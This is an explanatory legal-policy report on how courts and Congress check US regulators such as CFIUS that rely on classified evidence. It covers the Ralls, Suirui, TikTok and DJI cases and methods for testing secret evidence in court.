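# How courts and legislatures hold regulators that use secret evidence to account

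## What are these regulators, and why does secrecy make them hard to check?

Several civilian regulators in the United States decide cases partly on evidence that the people affected are not allowed to read. They have power over ordinary business and can undo a purchase, shut a supplier out of government contracts or stop an export. Some of their reasons come from intelligence agencies. The term hybrid body covers any civilian regulator or committee whose decisions rest partly on classified information or on the advice of security agencies.

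Most regulators publish their reasons, show the affected company the evidence and defend their decisions in court. Intelligence agencies work in secret and answer chiefly to a few committees of Congress, but they generally don't tell private companies what they may buy or sell. A hybrid body regulates what companies may buy or sell and has the same grounds as an intelligence agency for withholding its reasons.

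The best-known example is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risk. President Ford created it in 1975 out of concern about investment from oil-exporting countries. Takiguchi's *Economic Security as National Security* says that it took little active part in policy during its first years. Its role grew in 1988, when Congress, amid unease about Japanese purchases of defence-related firms, gave the President power to block foreign takeovers, and President Reagan put the committee in charge of the scheme. Laws passed in 2007 and 2018 widened its reach, which now includes some minority stakes and some purchases of land near military bases.

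### How a CFIUS case runs

The Treasury chairs the committee. The other eight voting members are the heads of the State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the US Trade Representative and the director of the White House science office. The Secretary of Agriculture joins for cases that involve farming. In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS also lists two nonvoting members, the Secretary of Labor and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the US intelligence agencies. Five White House offices observe.

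A case usually starts when the buyer and the American company file papers. Filing is voluntary for most deals, but a deal that CFIUS has never cleared stays open to challenge indefinitely, so companies with anything to worry about tend to file. The committee answers a short declaration within 30 days. It reviews a full notice for up to 45 days and, if a risk remains, can investigate for another 45 (plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances). Throughout, the parties have three business days to answer follow-up questions unless the committee grants them longer. At the end the committee clears the deal, settles on conditions that reduce the risk, or sends the case to the President, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision. To block a deal, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might act to impair national security and must conclude that other laws don't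 offer adequate protection.

The committee's governing statute, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, requires the DNI to analyse the threat within 30 days of the committee's accepting a notice, using the views of every relevant intelligence agency. The DNI has no policy role beyond that analysis. The members then weigh threat, vulnerability and consequence. CFIUS defines threat by the foreign buyer's intent and capability to do harm, vulnerability by the nature of the American business, and consequence by what could follow if the threat exploited the vulnerability. These aren't equally secret. The American company probably knows its own weak points better than any official does. Secret reporting matters most in judging the buyer's intent, which is also the point the buyer would most like to reply to.

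Very few of the committee's cases end with a public order, so the orders show little of its work. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) counts 347 filings in 2025, but only 11 presidential prohibitions in the committee's history, two of which were never enforced. In 2025 the committee attached conditions to 25 notices, and in seven cases the parties abandoned the deal because the committee could not resolve its concerns or because they refused its terms. Outsiders seldom hear of such outcomes. Brower and Weigel's *Are CFIUS Decisions Legally Vulnerable?* (2025) notes that CFIUS publishes no analyses and does not disclose the agreements it makes, and that companies have often accepted its terms, even selling assets, to avoid the publicity of a presidential order.

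Other American officials hold similar powers. A supply chain risk designation lets a US agency exclude a supplier's products from its contracts on security grounds. The Pentagon keeps a list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States, and being listed can also count against a company's business partners. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026), describes a case in which CFIUS noted that a listed company held an indirect stake in the buyer. The Commerce Department can send an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes an export licence requirement on a single company without public rulemaking.

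### Who decides what is secret, and who may read it

The executive branch mostly decides what information is classified, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2011). It does so under a presidential order, Executive Order 13526, which was still the basis for the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010) in July 2026. An authorized official may classify information that the government owns or controls if it falls within certain categories and the official can identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably cause. The official should leave the information unclassified when there is significant doubt, but that instruction gives nobody a right to go to court. So when a company fights a hybrid body, the body's own branch of government decides how much of the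 evidence the company may read.

A person normally needs two things to read classified material: a security clearance, granted after a background investigation, and a need to know that particular material. A Justice Department rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Access by persons outside the Executive Branch*, exempts members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and the judges of the federal appeals and district courts from the department's vetting. Law clerks, court reporters, translators and congressional aides still need the department's approval, and so do magistrate judges, who handle much of the preliminary work in the district courts. The usual constitutional explanation for the difference is that if the executive could vet judges and elected legislators, it could choose who supervises it.

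Judges and members of Congress are exempt from vetting, but that does not entitle them to see any particular file. A judge gets access through a case. In a suit against CFIUS, once the court decides that it needs classified evidence, the government must submit it for ex parte, in camera review, meaning that the judge reads it in private and the other side may not see it. Congress's access is less secure. It rests on the rules of each chamber and its committees, on custom, and on informal agreements between legislators and executive officials (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the informal agreements work only as long as both sides want them to.

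Companies have the least access to classified evidence. Under the Justice Department's rule, outsiders may see classified information only if they need it for a function that benefits the federal government, and only if the agency or foreign government that produced it has not forbidden the release. A contractor building a satellite meets the first condition more easily than a company challenging a government order. According to the rule, an expedited background investigation takes about 90 days, which is also the normal maximum for a CFIUS review and investigation combined, so a lawyer who began vetting when the case opened might not be approved until it closed.

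### Where the ordinary checks break

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies act, an agency gives reasons for its decision and assembles a record of the evidence behind them. The affected party reads the record and responds to it. If the party sues, a judge decides whether the decision was arbitrary, mostly by asking whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave an explanation that fits it.

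Classified evidence interferes at each handover. The agency can state its conclusion but not the fact that led to it, so its reasons explain little. The record splits into an open part and a secret part, and the party can answer only the open part. Due process, the constitutional rule that government may not take liberty or property without fair procedure, requires some minimum disclosure, and since a 2014 ruling in *Ralls v. CFIUS* the committee has sent parties the unclassified basis for its concerns. The judge can read everything but hears argument about the secret part only from the government. Suppose an intelligence report confuses the buyer with another firm of a similar name. The buyer could easily correct the error if it saw the report, but perhaps nobody else in the process knows enough to notice it.

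Secrecy weakens checks outside the courtroom in different ways. Federal law requires many multi-member agencies to meet in public, but they must discuss classified evidence in private, and Congress has exempted CFIUS from the open-meetings law entirely. Congress has also exempted companies' filings with CFIUS from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. An inspector general, who audits and investigates an agency from within, can hold a clearance and read the secret file, but the published report tends to give a finding without the facts that support it. The public versions of annual reports contain mostly statistics. If CFIUS recommends that the President block a deal, the statute directs it to notify Congress of the recommendation in the classified version of its annual report.

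Secrecy is only part of the problem. Takiguchi identifies two barriers to a court's reviewing the merits of a presidential block, and neither depends on classification. The Supreme Court has held that the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the President's actions, and the CFIUS statute contains a finality clause, which provides that the President's orders and findings are not subject to judicial review. Courts also cannot review the committee's recommendation to the President because, as Brower and Weigel explain, it settles nobody's rights by itself and so is not a final action. Penalties and final orders that the committee issues on its own authority may be open to challenge. McCusker (2025), in *CFIUS Gone Wild*, thinks the chance to challenge them is worth little, since a presidential order can make a suit over the committee's earlier order moot.

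Secrecy and limits on judicial review are therefore separate problems, and fixing one would not fix the other. Even if officials declassified an entire CFIUS file, the buyer still could not ask a court to decide whether the President was right about the threat. If Congress instead repealed the finality clause, the buyer could ask a court to decide that question, but would not have read the evidence against it.

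### What secrecy protects

There are serious reasons for secrecy. A report of what was said at a private meeting can identify the person who passed it on, and that person may go to prison or worse. Publishing an intercepted message warns its senders to change their equipment. CFIUS files pose a particular risk because the DNI's analysis must identify known gaps in the intelligence relevant to the case, and publishing it would reveal those gaps to hostile governments.

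Companies want secrecy as well. They give the committee the terms of unfinished deals, side agreements and details of their technology, and most of them do so voluntarily. They would presumably be more reluctant to file if competitors could read the filing, and CFIUS will not even confirm that one exists. Speed matters too, because buyers have financing to arrange and sellers have other offers. CFIUS reports that in 2025 it cleared 67 percent of transactions within the first 30 or 45 days, not counting days when it lacked funding. It probably could not do that with a full hearing in every case.

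Each of these arguments supports narrower secrecy than CFIUS practises. Commercial confidentiality is a reason to keep a filing from competitors, but not to keep the committee's reasoning from the company that made the filing. The need for speed is a reason to avoid a long hearing before the decision, but a weak reason to avoid a careful review afterwards. Protecting a source may mean withholding a document, but the committee can often still disclose its gist. Brower and Weigel point out that the committee withholds even the unclassified analysis it prepares, before acting, of whether a deal falls within its jurisdiction. The parties do not receive this analysis, although it draws on their own papers.

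Secrecy also hurts the government, because outsiders can't tell its honest decisions from political ones. When Japan's Nippon Steel tried to buy U.S. Steel, the sitting president and both parties' presidential candidates criticised the deal, reportedly before CFIUS had finished its analysis. President Biden blocked it in January 2025. President Trump then reopened the review and reversed the order, with an agreement that gave the government some rights in the company. McCusker, writing about the controversy, found very little published about the security threat and a good deal about the political advantage of blocking the bid. The new agreement may have removed a danger described in the classified file, but someone without access to that file can't tell.

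### Five tests for a check

A check, for these purposes, is any arrangement by which someone other than the decider can find a mistake or an abuse and get it put right. Five questions help to sort the useful ones from the ornamental:

1. Does the check learn of the decision in time? An error found after a company has sold its business is mostly of interest to historians.
2. Can it see the evidence, including the classified part? Without that, the reviewer is judging how well the government writes summaries.
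3. Is it independent of the decider? It matters who appoints the reviewers, who can dismiss them and who controls their access to the files.
4. Can it change the outcome, whether by cancelling the decision, sending it back or making it too costly to keep?
5. Can the public tell whether it worked? A check that operates wholly in secret asks for the same trust as the body it is checking.

An arrangement can do well on some of these and fail badly on others. The CFIUS statute entitles certain congressional leaders and committee heads to a briefing on any case they ask about, classified if necessary, and it sends the DNI's threat analysis to the intelligence committees of both chambers. This gives people who do not work for the President good access to evidence, but only after CFIUS has finished with the case, and they must keep company filings as confidential as CFIUS does. A federal appeals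 judge has life tenure and can read the classified record, but cannot overturn the President's finding of a threat. The DNI sees the intelligence within the first month, while there is still time to stop a mistake, but has no vote and can be fired by the President, who makes the final decision.

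## What did Ralls v. CFIUS win for companies, and has it held?

Until 2014, CFIUS could persuade the President to undo a purchase without telling the buyer why. Ralls v. CFIUS, a lawsuit over four small wind farms in Oregon, won buyers a narrow right to learn the government's unclassified reasons and answer them before the President blocks a deal. No court examined whether CFIUS was respecting that right until May 2026, when one ruled in CFIUS's favor.

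### Wind turbines by a bombing range

Ralls Corporation was an American company with two Chinese owners, both executives of Sany, a Chinese manufacturer. It planned to build wind farms in the United States with Sany's turbines to show American customers that they worked. In March 2012 it bought four companies in north-central Oregon, each with the rights to a five-turbine project. Three of the sites lay within seven miles of restricted airspace that includes a Navy bombing zone, and the fourth lay inside that airspace. When the Navy objected to the fourth site, Ralls agreed to move it, but to another spot in the same airspace. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2013), which took Ralls's allegations as true for the purpose of the ruling.

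Ralls notified CFIUS only on June 28, about three months after buying the four companies. It answered the committee's questions and met with it once. According to Ralls, the officials at that meeting disclosed no evidence of a security risk. On July 25 CFIUS issued an interim order, which it amended a week later. Ralls had to stop building, clear its equipment off the land and keep everyone away except approved US citizens removing the equipment. It could not sell the companies until it had removed the equipment and given CFIUS ten business days to object to the buyer.

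Ralls sued late on September 12. The committee sent its report to the President the next day, and on September 28 President Obama prohibited the purchase, the first such order in 22 years. He gave Ralls 14 days to remove every structure and 90 days to sell. He made the two findings the statute requires but did not explain either.

Ralls therefore had no way of telling which argument to make. It alleged that turbines from a Danish and a German manufacturer already stood in the same restricted airspace, and that dozens or hundreds of other foreign-made, foreign-owned turbines stood in or near the western part of it. Those turbines were a good answer if the Navy was worried about tall objects near low-flying aircraft, but irrelevant if it was worried about Chinese technicians watching the aircraft, in which case Ralls might have done better to offer an American maintenance crew.

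### Two dismissals

Judge Amy Berman Jackson dismissed the case in two stages. In February 2013 she dismissed the claims that the President had exceeded his powers and had treated Ralls worse than other foreign owners. She ruled that deciding either claim would require her to assess the merits of the President's findings, which the finality clause forbids. She also dismissed the claims against CFIUS's own order as moot, because the President had revoked it. She let the due process claim stand for the time being because it concerned how the government had reached its decision, not whether the decision was right.

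In October 2013 she dismissed that claim as well. She reasoned that Ralls had no protected property interest because it had bought the companies knowing that the President could undo the purchase, and had passed up the chance to get clearance beforehand. She also thought Ralls had received enough process, because it had been able to submit information and meet the officials.

### How the appeal court reasoned

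In July 2014, three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many suits against the government, unanimously reversed her in an opinion by Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson. Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026) at one point mistakenly attributes the ruling to the Federal Circuit, a different court in Washington that deals largely with patents.

The government argued that the finality clause barred the courts from hearing the case. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014), the D.C. Circuit presumed that courts could hear a constitutional claim unless there was clear and convincing evidence that Congress meant the statute to prevent it. The court found no such evidence in the text or legislative history. The clause covers the decision to prohibit a deal and the findings behind it, but not a complaint about how officials treated the buyer beforehand.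 Congress's oversight of CFIUS did not help the government either, because legislators can oversee a committee without meaning to replace the courts.

The political question doctrine, under which judges leave some matters wholly to the elected branches, did not stop the case, because judges routinely decide whether someone should have seen the evidence before losing their property. The court did not review whether a foreign buyer threatens national security, which may well be a matter for the elected branches.

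The court then considered whether the government had taken property that the Constitution protects, since a due process claim fails otherwise. Under Oregon law, Ralls owned the four companies outright from the day the sale closed. The judges reasoned that a federal power to undo the purchase did not make that ownership less complete. Otherwise, the government could escape the Due Process Clause by announcing in advance that it might take property. They also concluded that Ralls had not waived its rights by failing to seek approval first.

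Oddly, this part of the ruling gives clearer protection to a buyer who closes first and files later, as Ralls did, than to one who waits for clearance, as CFIUS would prefer. The first buyer plainly owns something, but the second has only a contract to buy, and *Ralls* does not settle how much protection a contract gets. Perhaps the American seller's right to dispose of its own business would provide the missing protection, but a court would have to accept that new argument.

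To decide how much process Ralls should have had, the court used the standard test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped without first giving him a hearing. Under *Mathews*, a court weighs what the person stands to lose against the government's interest, which includes the cost and trouble of any extra procedure. It also considers how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk. Eldridge lost because the Supreme Court thought that written medical evidence was fairly reliable and that he could have a full hearing later.

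Ralls had a better case on each point. It stood to lose property worth about $6 million. The risk of a mistake was high because the company had answered the committee's questions without knowing which answers mattered, so it had never been able to address the government's actual concern. Showing it the unclassified material would have taken little effort, since the documents already existed and officials had already judged that they contained no secrets. The court accepted that national security was a strong interest, but held that it justified withholding only the classified evidence.

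The D.C. Circuit had already given much the same protections to suspected terrorist organisations, and a wind farm developer could hardly be entitled to less. When the State Department lists a group as a foreign terrorist organisation, banks must freeze its money and anyone who knowingly gives it material support commits a crime. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the court held that a group with property in the United States must ordinarily be told that the Secretary of State is considering listing it, see the unclassified material and have a chance to respond. In *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. Department of State* (2010), the court ruled that officials had shown the group the unclassified material too late, after they had already decided to keep the group on the list.

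The court held that, before the President acted, Ralls should have received notice of the proposed action, access to the unclassified evidence, and an opportunity to rebut it. The judges found a clear violation even though they conceded that a rebuttal might not have changed the President's mind.

The court also revived the claims against CFIUS's own order. An interim order lasts only the few weeks until the President decides, so no lawsuit over one could finish in time. The court applied an exception to the mootness rule for disputes that keep recurring but end before a court can rule. This partly answers McCusker's objection that a presidential order can moot a suit against the committee, but a ruling that an expired order was unlawful still comes too late for a company that has lost a building season.

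### What Ralls itself got

The appeal court returned the case to Judge Jackson with instructions that Ralls should get, in the words of Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014), "access to unclassified evidence on which the President relied" and an opportunity to respond. It did not cancel the presidential order or give back the wind farms. The government then handed over unclassified documents, but the two sides settled in the autumn of 2015, so outsiders never learned whether an informed reply would have changed the President's decision. According to Sany, the settlement let Ralls transfer the four projects to a buyer of its choice, and the government accepted that Ralls's other American wind farms raised no security problem.

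The settlement was a respectable result for a company that had spent three years in court, though Ralls still had to give up the projects. It ended the revived claims against the committee's interim order, so the district court never decided the question the D.C. Circuit had left to it, whether CFIUS had exceeded its powers when it stopped the building work.

Officials who have to reopen a decision sometimes change it, as they did for the Iranian group from the 2010 case. After a further delay, the D.C. Circuit gave the Secretary of State four months to decide, and the department took the group off the terrorist list on September 28, 2012. The procedure was not the only reason, since many former American officials had lobbied for the group, and its agreement to leave its base in Iraq also mattered a good deal.

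### Letters, and a new court

CFIUS responded to *Ralls* with the due process letter, in which it tells the parties its security concerns and the unclassified basis for them and invites a reply. Companies can usually also use the letter to work out what they might offer to address those concerns.

Ralls started in a district court and then appealed. In 2018, Congress amended the statute so that anyone bringing a civil action to challenge an action or finding under it must file in the D.C. Circuit, where judges normally work from the government's written record and do not hear witnesses. The amendment left the finality clause and the right to procedure in place.

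Few companies have used the new route, and for years none of them got a decision about the letters. In November 2020, TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance, challenged an order to sell TikTok's American business before the D.C. Circuit, which put the case on hold after the presidency changed hands. Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel went to the same court in January 2025, days after President Biden blocked their merger, arguing that he had made up his mind before the review finished. That case also stopped after President Trump ordered a new review. A district court eventually issued the ruling that lawyers had been waiting for, in a suit the government had started.

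### United States v. Suirui

Jupiter Systems, a California company with about 30 employees, makes processors that show many video feeds on one wall of screens. Its customers include every branch of the US military and a government nuclear research laboratory. Suirui Group, a Beijing videoconferencing firm, bought Jupiter for $7.5 million in February 2020. According to The Wire China's *Behind the Screens* (2026), Suirui did not notify CFIUS because it thought the deal was too small and the paperwork might be too expensive. CFIUS found out four years later, and its first emails bounced because they were addressed to a chief executive who had left.

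More than a dozen sets of questions followed. On December 30, 2024, CFIUS told Jupiter that it had found national security risks. A core concern was that China Mobile, a state-owned company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, held 8.9 percent of Suirui. The committee offered to let Suirui keep Jupiter if Suirui became a passive owner with limited access to Jupiter's products and data, Jupiter's top executives were US citizens, outsiders audited Jupiter's cybersecurity, and Jupiter disclosed its foreign ownership to the public. The companies refused.

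The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Suirui Group Co., Ltd* (2026) gives the government's version of what came next. CFIUS rejected the companies' notice in January 2025 because they had answered its questions late. They would not file another, and in April CFIUS opened a formal review on its own initiative. It concluded that conditions would no longer be enough. On July 8 President Trump ordered Suirui to sell within 120 days. Officials extended the deadline twice, finally to February 3, 2026, and sued six days after Suirui missed it.

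Attorneys General had been able to bring such a suit since 1988, but the Justice Department says none had. The department asked the court to enforce the order and to issue a preliminary injunction putting Jupiter under a receiver while the case continued. Both sides agreed that the court could not review the President's findings and that Suirui still owned Jupiter. That left the companies to rely on *Ralls*, arguing that CFIUS had not shown them the evidence that decision entitled them to see, and that the court therefore could not enforce the order.

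### May a defendant rely on Ralls at all?

The government replied that they had chosen the wrong court. Since 2018, only the D.C. Circuit may hear a civil action challenging a decision under the statute, and the government argued that a due process defence amounted to such a challenge.

Judge Amir Ali rejected the argument on May 26, 2026. He relied mostly on the text, reasoning that the companies had not brought a civil action but were defending one brought by the government. He also relied on *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court observed that Congress can easily say so when it wants to stop defendants from disputing a rule or order, and that judges should not presume such a bar when Congress is silent.

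An older Supreme Court case, *Yakus v. United States* (1944), supported the government. It held that people on trial for breaking wartime price controls could not argue that the controls were invalid, because Congress had given that question to a special court. But Congress had also expressly barred every other court from considering the question, and the CFIUS statute has no such provision. Yale Journal on Regulation's *The Right to Raise Due Process Defenses in CFIUS Enforcement Actions*, an essay by the lawyers Katherine Rooney and Steven Levy, defends the ruling and cites the report that accompanied the law when Congress passed it in 1988. The report said that courts could review matters other than the President's findings, such as whether the Attorney General had acted in time. A company would naturally raise that point as a defence, after the Attorney General had sued.

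The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could settle the matter by amending the statute, but warns that a law barring such defences might be unconstitutional. For now, a company that has lost its case before the President doesn't have to start a second one to complain about the procedure. It can wait for the government to sue, although Suirui's experience suggests that waiting is expensive.

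### The evidence, or a summary of it?

The companies had won the right to make the argument, but the argument failed. They complained that the due process letters only summarised the government's concerns and that CFIUS had withheld the underlying unclassified material. Judge Ali found that the committee's correspondence had disclosed its concerns and the unclassified evidence it relied on, and that the companies had been able to answer both. He concluded that this was probably sufficient. At this stage, the government only had to show that it was likely to win.

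The dispute matters because lawyers do not agree on what *Ralls* requires. The D.C. Circuit wrote of notice of the evidence and access to it. Freshfields describes the ruling as requiring "notice, including an unclassified summary of the record". A summary may be adequate. If a letter states that China Mobile owns 8.9 percent of Suirui, Suirui can check the figure against its own list of shareholders without any document from the government. But if a letter refers to public reporting of the buyer's ties to the Chinese military, the buyer would want to know which report, since it might be ten years old, badly translated or about another company. If officials have misread a source, their summary will repeat the mistake, and only someone who sees the source can correct it.

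*Suirui* does not show which standard will hold in a case like that. Much of what worried CFIUS came from the companies' own answers or was already public. Suirui told the committee about its sales to Chinese government bodies, the subsidies it had received, and a subsidiary that was pursuing "military business" in China. The companies exchanged letters and questions with CFIUS for months before breaking off the exchange themselves. On these facts, a judge was unlikely to find that they had no idea what the case against them was. A better test would be a case in which the buyer had answered every question on time but received only a two-page letter because most of the file was secret.

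The D.C. Circuit may have to assess whether the letters were good enough. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Suirui And Jupiter Systems Appeal Injunction, Receiver Order*, reported on May 29 that all the companies had appealed. The appeal is about whether Judge Ali was right to appoint a receiver at this early stage. That depends partly on whether the government is likely to win, which depends on the letters.

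### Taking control of the company

The enforcement suit gave the court a limited opportunity to examine the evidence of danger, which the finality clause prevents in an ordinary challenge. To get a preliminary injunction, the government had to prove that it would suffer irreparable harm without one. Judge Ali held that the President's finding, which he could not review, was not enough to prove this, and he examined the evidence himself.

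The government did not need much evidence, and it did not have to show that Suirui had misused anything. It pointed to Jupiter's place in military systems, China Mobile's right to appoint a member of Suirui's board, and Chinese laws that oblige companies to help the intelligence services. The companies objected that the President's order came more than five years after the purchase, a delay that did not suggest an emergency. They could also have noted that a part of the Defense Department bought Jupiter processors for a military installation in December 2025 and again in March 2026, the month after the government sued. Judge Ali still found the danger imminent because, in his view, it came from Suirui's control of Jupiter, whatever Suirui had done with that control so far.

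He put Jupiter under a receiver, Bradley Sharp, who took charge of its business and assets while Suirui remained the nominal owner. He reasoned that monitoring or more time would not be enough, because either would leave Suirui in control. He largely adopted the government's terms for the receivership. The companies had insisted that Suirui stay in charge and had proposed no terms of their own, which in hindsight looks like a mistake.

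On June 3 he refused to suspend the receivership during the appeal. A week later the companies filed their formal answer to the suit. They repeated the due process defence and added a claim that the government was taking their property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. The receiver reported on June 17 that Jupiter's cash would last until about the middle of July.

In early August, Jupiter Systems was on the verge of bankruptcy, according to The Wire China's *Jupiter Systems, Part II*. It had recently had less than $1 million in the bank, and the only offer of help had come from Suirui, the owner that the government was trying to remove. Suirui was still fighting in court. "When anything is the first, it's usually not going to be the quickest," the lawyer Loyaan Egal said in Morgan Lewis' *Jupiter's Descent, The Wire China* (2026). He also said that companies remain entitled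 to due process even after the government has identified a security concern. If Jupiter fails, the ruling on the appeal may come after the company has ceased to exist, and the armed forces will have lost a supplier of more than twenty years.

### How much is the right worth?

The plainest criticism of *Ralls* is that a company can win its case and still lose its business. The decision guarantees only a fair procedure, so a President who skipped a step can go back, take it and sign the same order again. The Yale Journal on Regulation essay concedes this but argues that a claim is still useful because it takes time, and a new administration may see the threat differently. Nippon Steel's case fits this pattern, although nobody can say whether the lawsuit influenced President Trump's change of course. Delay helps a buyer that has the money to wait and an election ahead that goes its way. It did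 very little for Jupiter, which told officials at one point during the negotiations that it had two weeks' cash left.

A right to reply can also work without a lawsuit, by catching errors before the President decides. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because CFIUS doesn't publish its letters or the replies to them. Freshfields, a law firm that handles these cases, advises companies that they will usually do better to negotiate conditions than to dispute that a risk exists, unless there has been a clear factual misunderstanding. It adds that when the investor is Chinese, CFIUS can generally construct a threat argument once it has found a serious weakness in the American business. The right to reply is still useful for correcting factual misunderstandings, but this advice suggests that companies mostly treat the letter as the start of a negotiation.

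*Ralls* may also give officials a reason to classify evidence they would rather not show, because they must disclose unclassified evidence but may withhold classified evidence. The presidential order on classification forbids classifying material to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment, but the officials who apply that rule are the ones with a motive to break it. No public evidence shows that CFIUS has classified material to keep it out of a due process letter, though it is hard to see how such evidence would become public. A company can also be denied evidence it could have answered without anyone intending to hide it. An analyst who has a newspaper article and an intercepted message that prove the same point may cite only the message because it is the stronger source, so the article never enters the file.

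Some critics think the court gave companies too much. The best version of this view is in Judge Jackson's second ruling. The buyer knew the rules and could have asked for clearance before spending any money but chose not to, so it should not have a stronger claim than a buyer who asked first. The D.C. Circuit's answer, that property is still property however rashly someone acquired it, is sound law, but it favours the less careful buyer. There is also a security argument. Suirui's founder told American officials in a December 2025 email that after every meeting with them the company promptly reported the details to the Chinese authorities. CFIUS has to assume that officials in Beijing will read whatever it writes to such a company, and even unclassified reasons, taken together, may reveal what American agencies are watching. This is a stronger argument for drafting the letters carefully than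 for sending none, because the committee has to tell a buyer roughly what is wrong if it wants to negotiate conditions.

Critics who think companies got too little have, on the whole, the stronger case. Brower and Weigel's complaint that CFIUS withholds even its unclassified analysis of its own jurisdiction from the parties remains valid after *Suirui*, and the finality clause remains in force. *Ralls* requires the government to let a company respond, but the President can still reject that response without explaining why.

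The right also doesn't cover secret evidence, which is where a company may need it most. During the *Suirui* hearings, someone asked Sarah Oldham, a CFIUS official, whether there had ever been a breach through Jupiter's products. The answer would have either greatly strengthened the government's case or helped the companies, but Oldham replied that she couldn't discuss it "without getting into classified information".

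## How can a court test evidence that one side may not see?

A judge can usually get the kind of answer Oldham withheld, but only with the company out of the room. American courts mostly either ignore secret evidence or let the judge read it alone. Other methods include having another person read the evidence and telling the company part of what is in the file.

| Method | Does the judge use the secret evidence? | What does the company learn? | Who can dispute the secret evidence? |
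|---|---|---|---|
| Public record alone | No | Everything the judge relies on | Nobody needs to |
| Ex parte, in camera review | Yes | Nothing secret | Nobody |
| Unclassified summary | Usually | The summary | The company, as far as the summary allows |
| Cleared lawyer | Yes | Nothing secret | The company's own lawyer, who can't discuss it with the company |
| Special advocate | Yes | Nothing secret, but sometimes a summary | The special advocate |
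| State secrets privilege | No, though the judge may read it to rule on the privilege | Nothing secret | Nobody, because the evidence leaves the case |

### Deciding without the secrets

In 2024 Congress passed a law that would shut TikTok out of the United States unless its owner, ByteDance, sold it. When TikTok sued, the government defended the law partly with classified filings and gave TikTok a copy with the secret passages removed. According to Lawfare, TikTok's lawyers asked the court to exclude the classified evidence or, if it wouldn't, to appoint a special master, an outsider who assists a judge, to reduce the harm of admitting evidence they couldn't answer.

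The D.C. Circuit (2024) upheld the law that December. It let the government file the classified material but based its decision only on the public filings, so it dismissed the request for a special master as moot. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* in January 2025, noting in a footnote that it too had relied only on the public record.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that he was pleased about this. He wrote that secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns", because the government must ordinarily show people its evidence so that they can try to prove it untrue. He thought there might be a way to give the excluded side a similar chance in cases involving classified evidence, and suggested that Congress or the committee that drafts federal court rules consider the question.

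Deciding a case on the public record is the fairest method for a company because it can read all the evidence against it. TikTok still lost on a public record that described the data the app collected on 170 million American users and the Chinese laws that could force ByteDance to hand it over. The justices gave considerable weight to Congress's prediction of what China might do with the data.

Courts have found the government's evidence weaker in other companies' cases. AsiaOne's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (2026) reports that in August a judge barred the Pentagon from listing WuXi AppTec, a Chinese biotechnology company, as a Chinese military company, because the government lacked evidence. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the record behind the government's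 measures against Anthropic, an American AI company, "slim".

### When the reason itself is secret

A court can't decide a case on the public record if that record doesn't contain the government's reason. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, faced this problem when it challenged its place on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

The Pentagon first listed DJI in October 2022 and has kept it on the list since. After relisting it in January 2025, the department gave the company a report explaining why. In it, the department found that DJI knowingly received help from the Chinese government through programmes connected to military planning, and that DJI contributed to China's defence industrial base. Officials had blacked out every word of the explanation for the second finding except the heading.

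DJI asked for the classified material in March 2025, according to Law360. *Judge May Review Classified DOD Evidence In DJI Drone Case* (Foretek, 2025) reported that the trial judge, Paul Friedman, said in July that he might need to see it. In September he ruled for the Pentagon without reading it. He found support for the second finding in the government's legal briefs and other parts of the report.

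In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), decided on August 14, the D.C. Circuit held that this was a mistake. Judge Bradley Garcia applied the Chenery principle, named after a Supreme Court case from the 1940s. Under that principle, a court must judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency relied on, not by better ones that its lawyers or the judge thought of later. Congress had told the Secretary of Defense to decide which companies belonged on the list, so the court had to review the Secretary's reason, and nobody outside the government knew what it was. Garcia pointed out that if the blacked-out passage had nothing to do with the facts the government's lawyers were now citing, Judge Friedman would have approved reasoning that the Secretary had never adopted.

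The government asked the appeal judges to read the classified report themselves. They declined, because appeal courts generally let the trial judge examine evidence first, and sent the case back. Judge Friedman may now read the report and decide whether it supports the finding. He may also consider whether to give DJI or its lawyers some form of access. Quinn Emanuel's *Litigator of the Week* (2026) mentions that one of DJI's lawyers, Sam Nitze, has a top-secret clearance and that the team argued he should be allowed to read the evidence.

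DJI's victory was narrower than the company suggested. The court found no public reason that it could test, but the blacked-out passage may contain a very good one. A DJI spokesperson said the court had found insufficient evidence in the public record, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*.

DJI lost its other arguments, including one about evidence it could read. The Pentagon had cited a news article reporting that a Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 technology centres, which "enjoy" subsidies and tax breaks. DJI replied that this showed only that it was eligible for these benefits, but the court found the Pentagon's reading reasonable. DJI was able to dispute what the article meant, which it could not do with the blacked-out passage.

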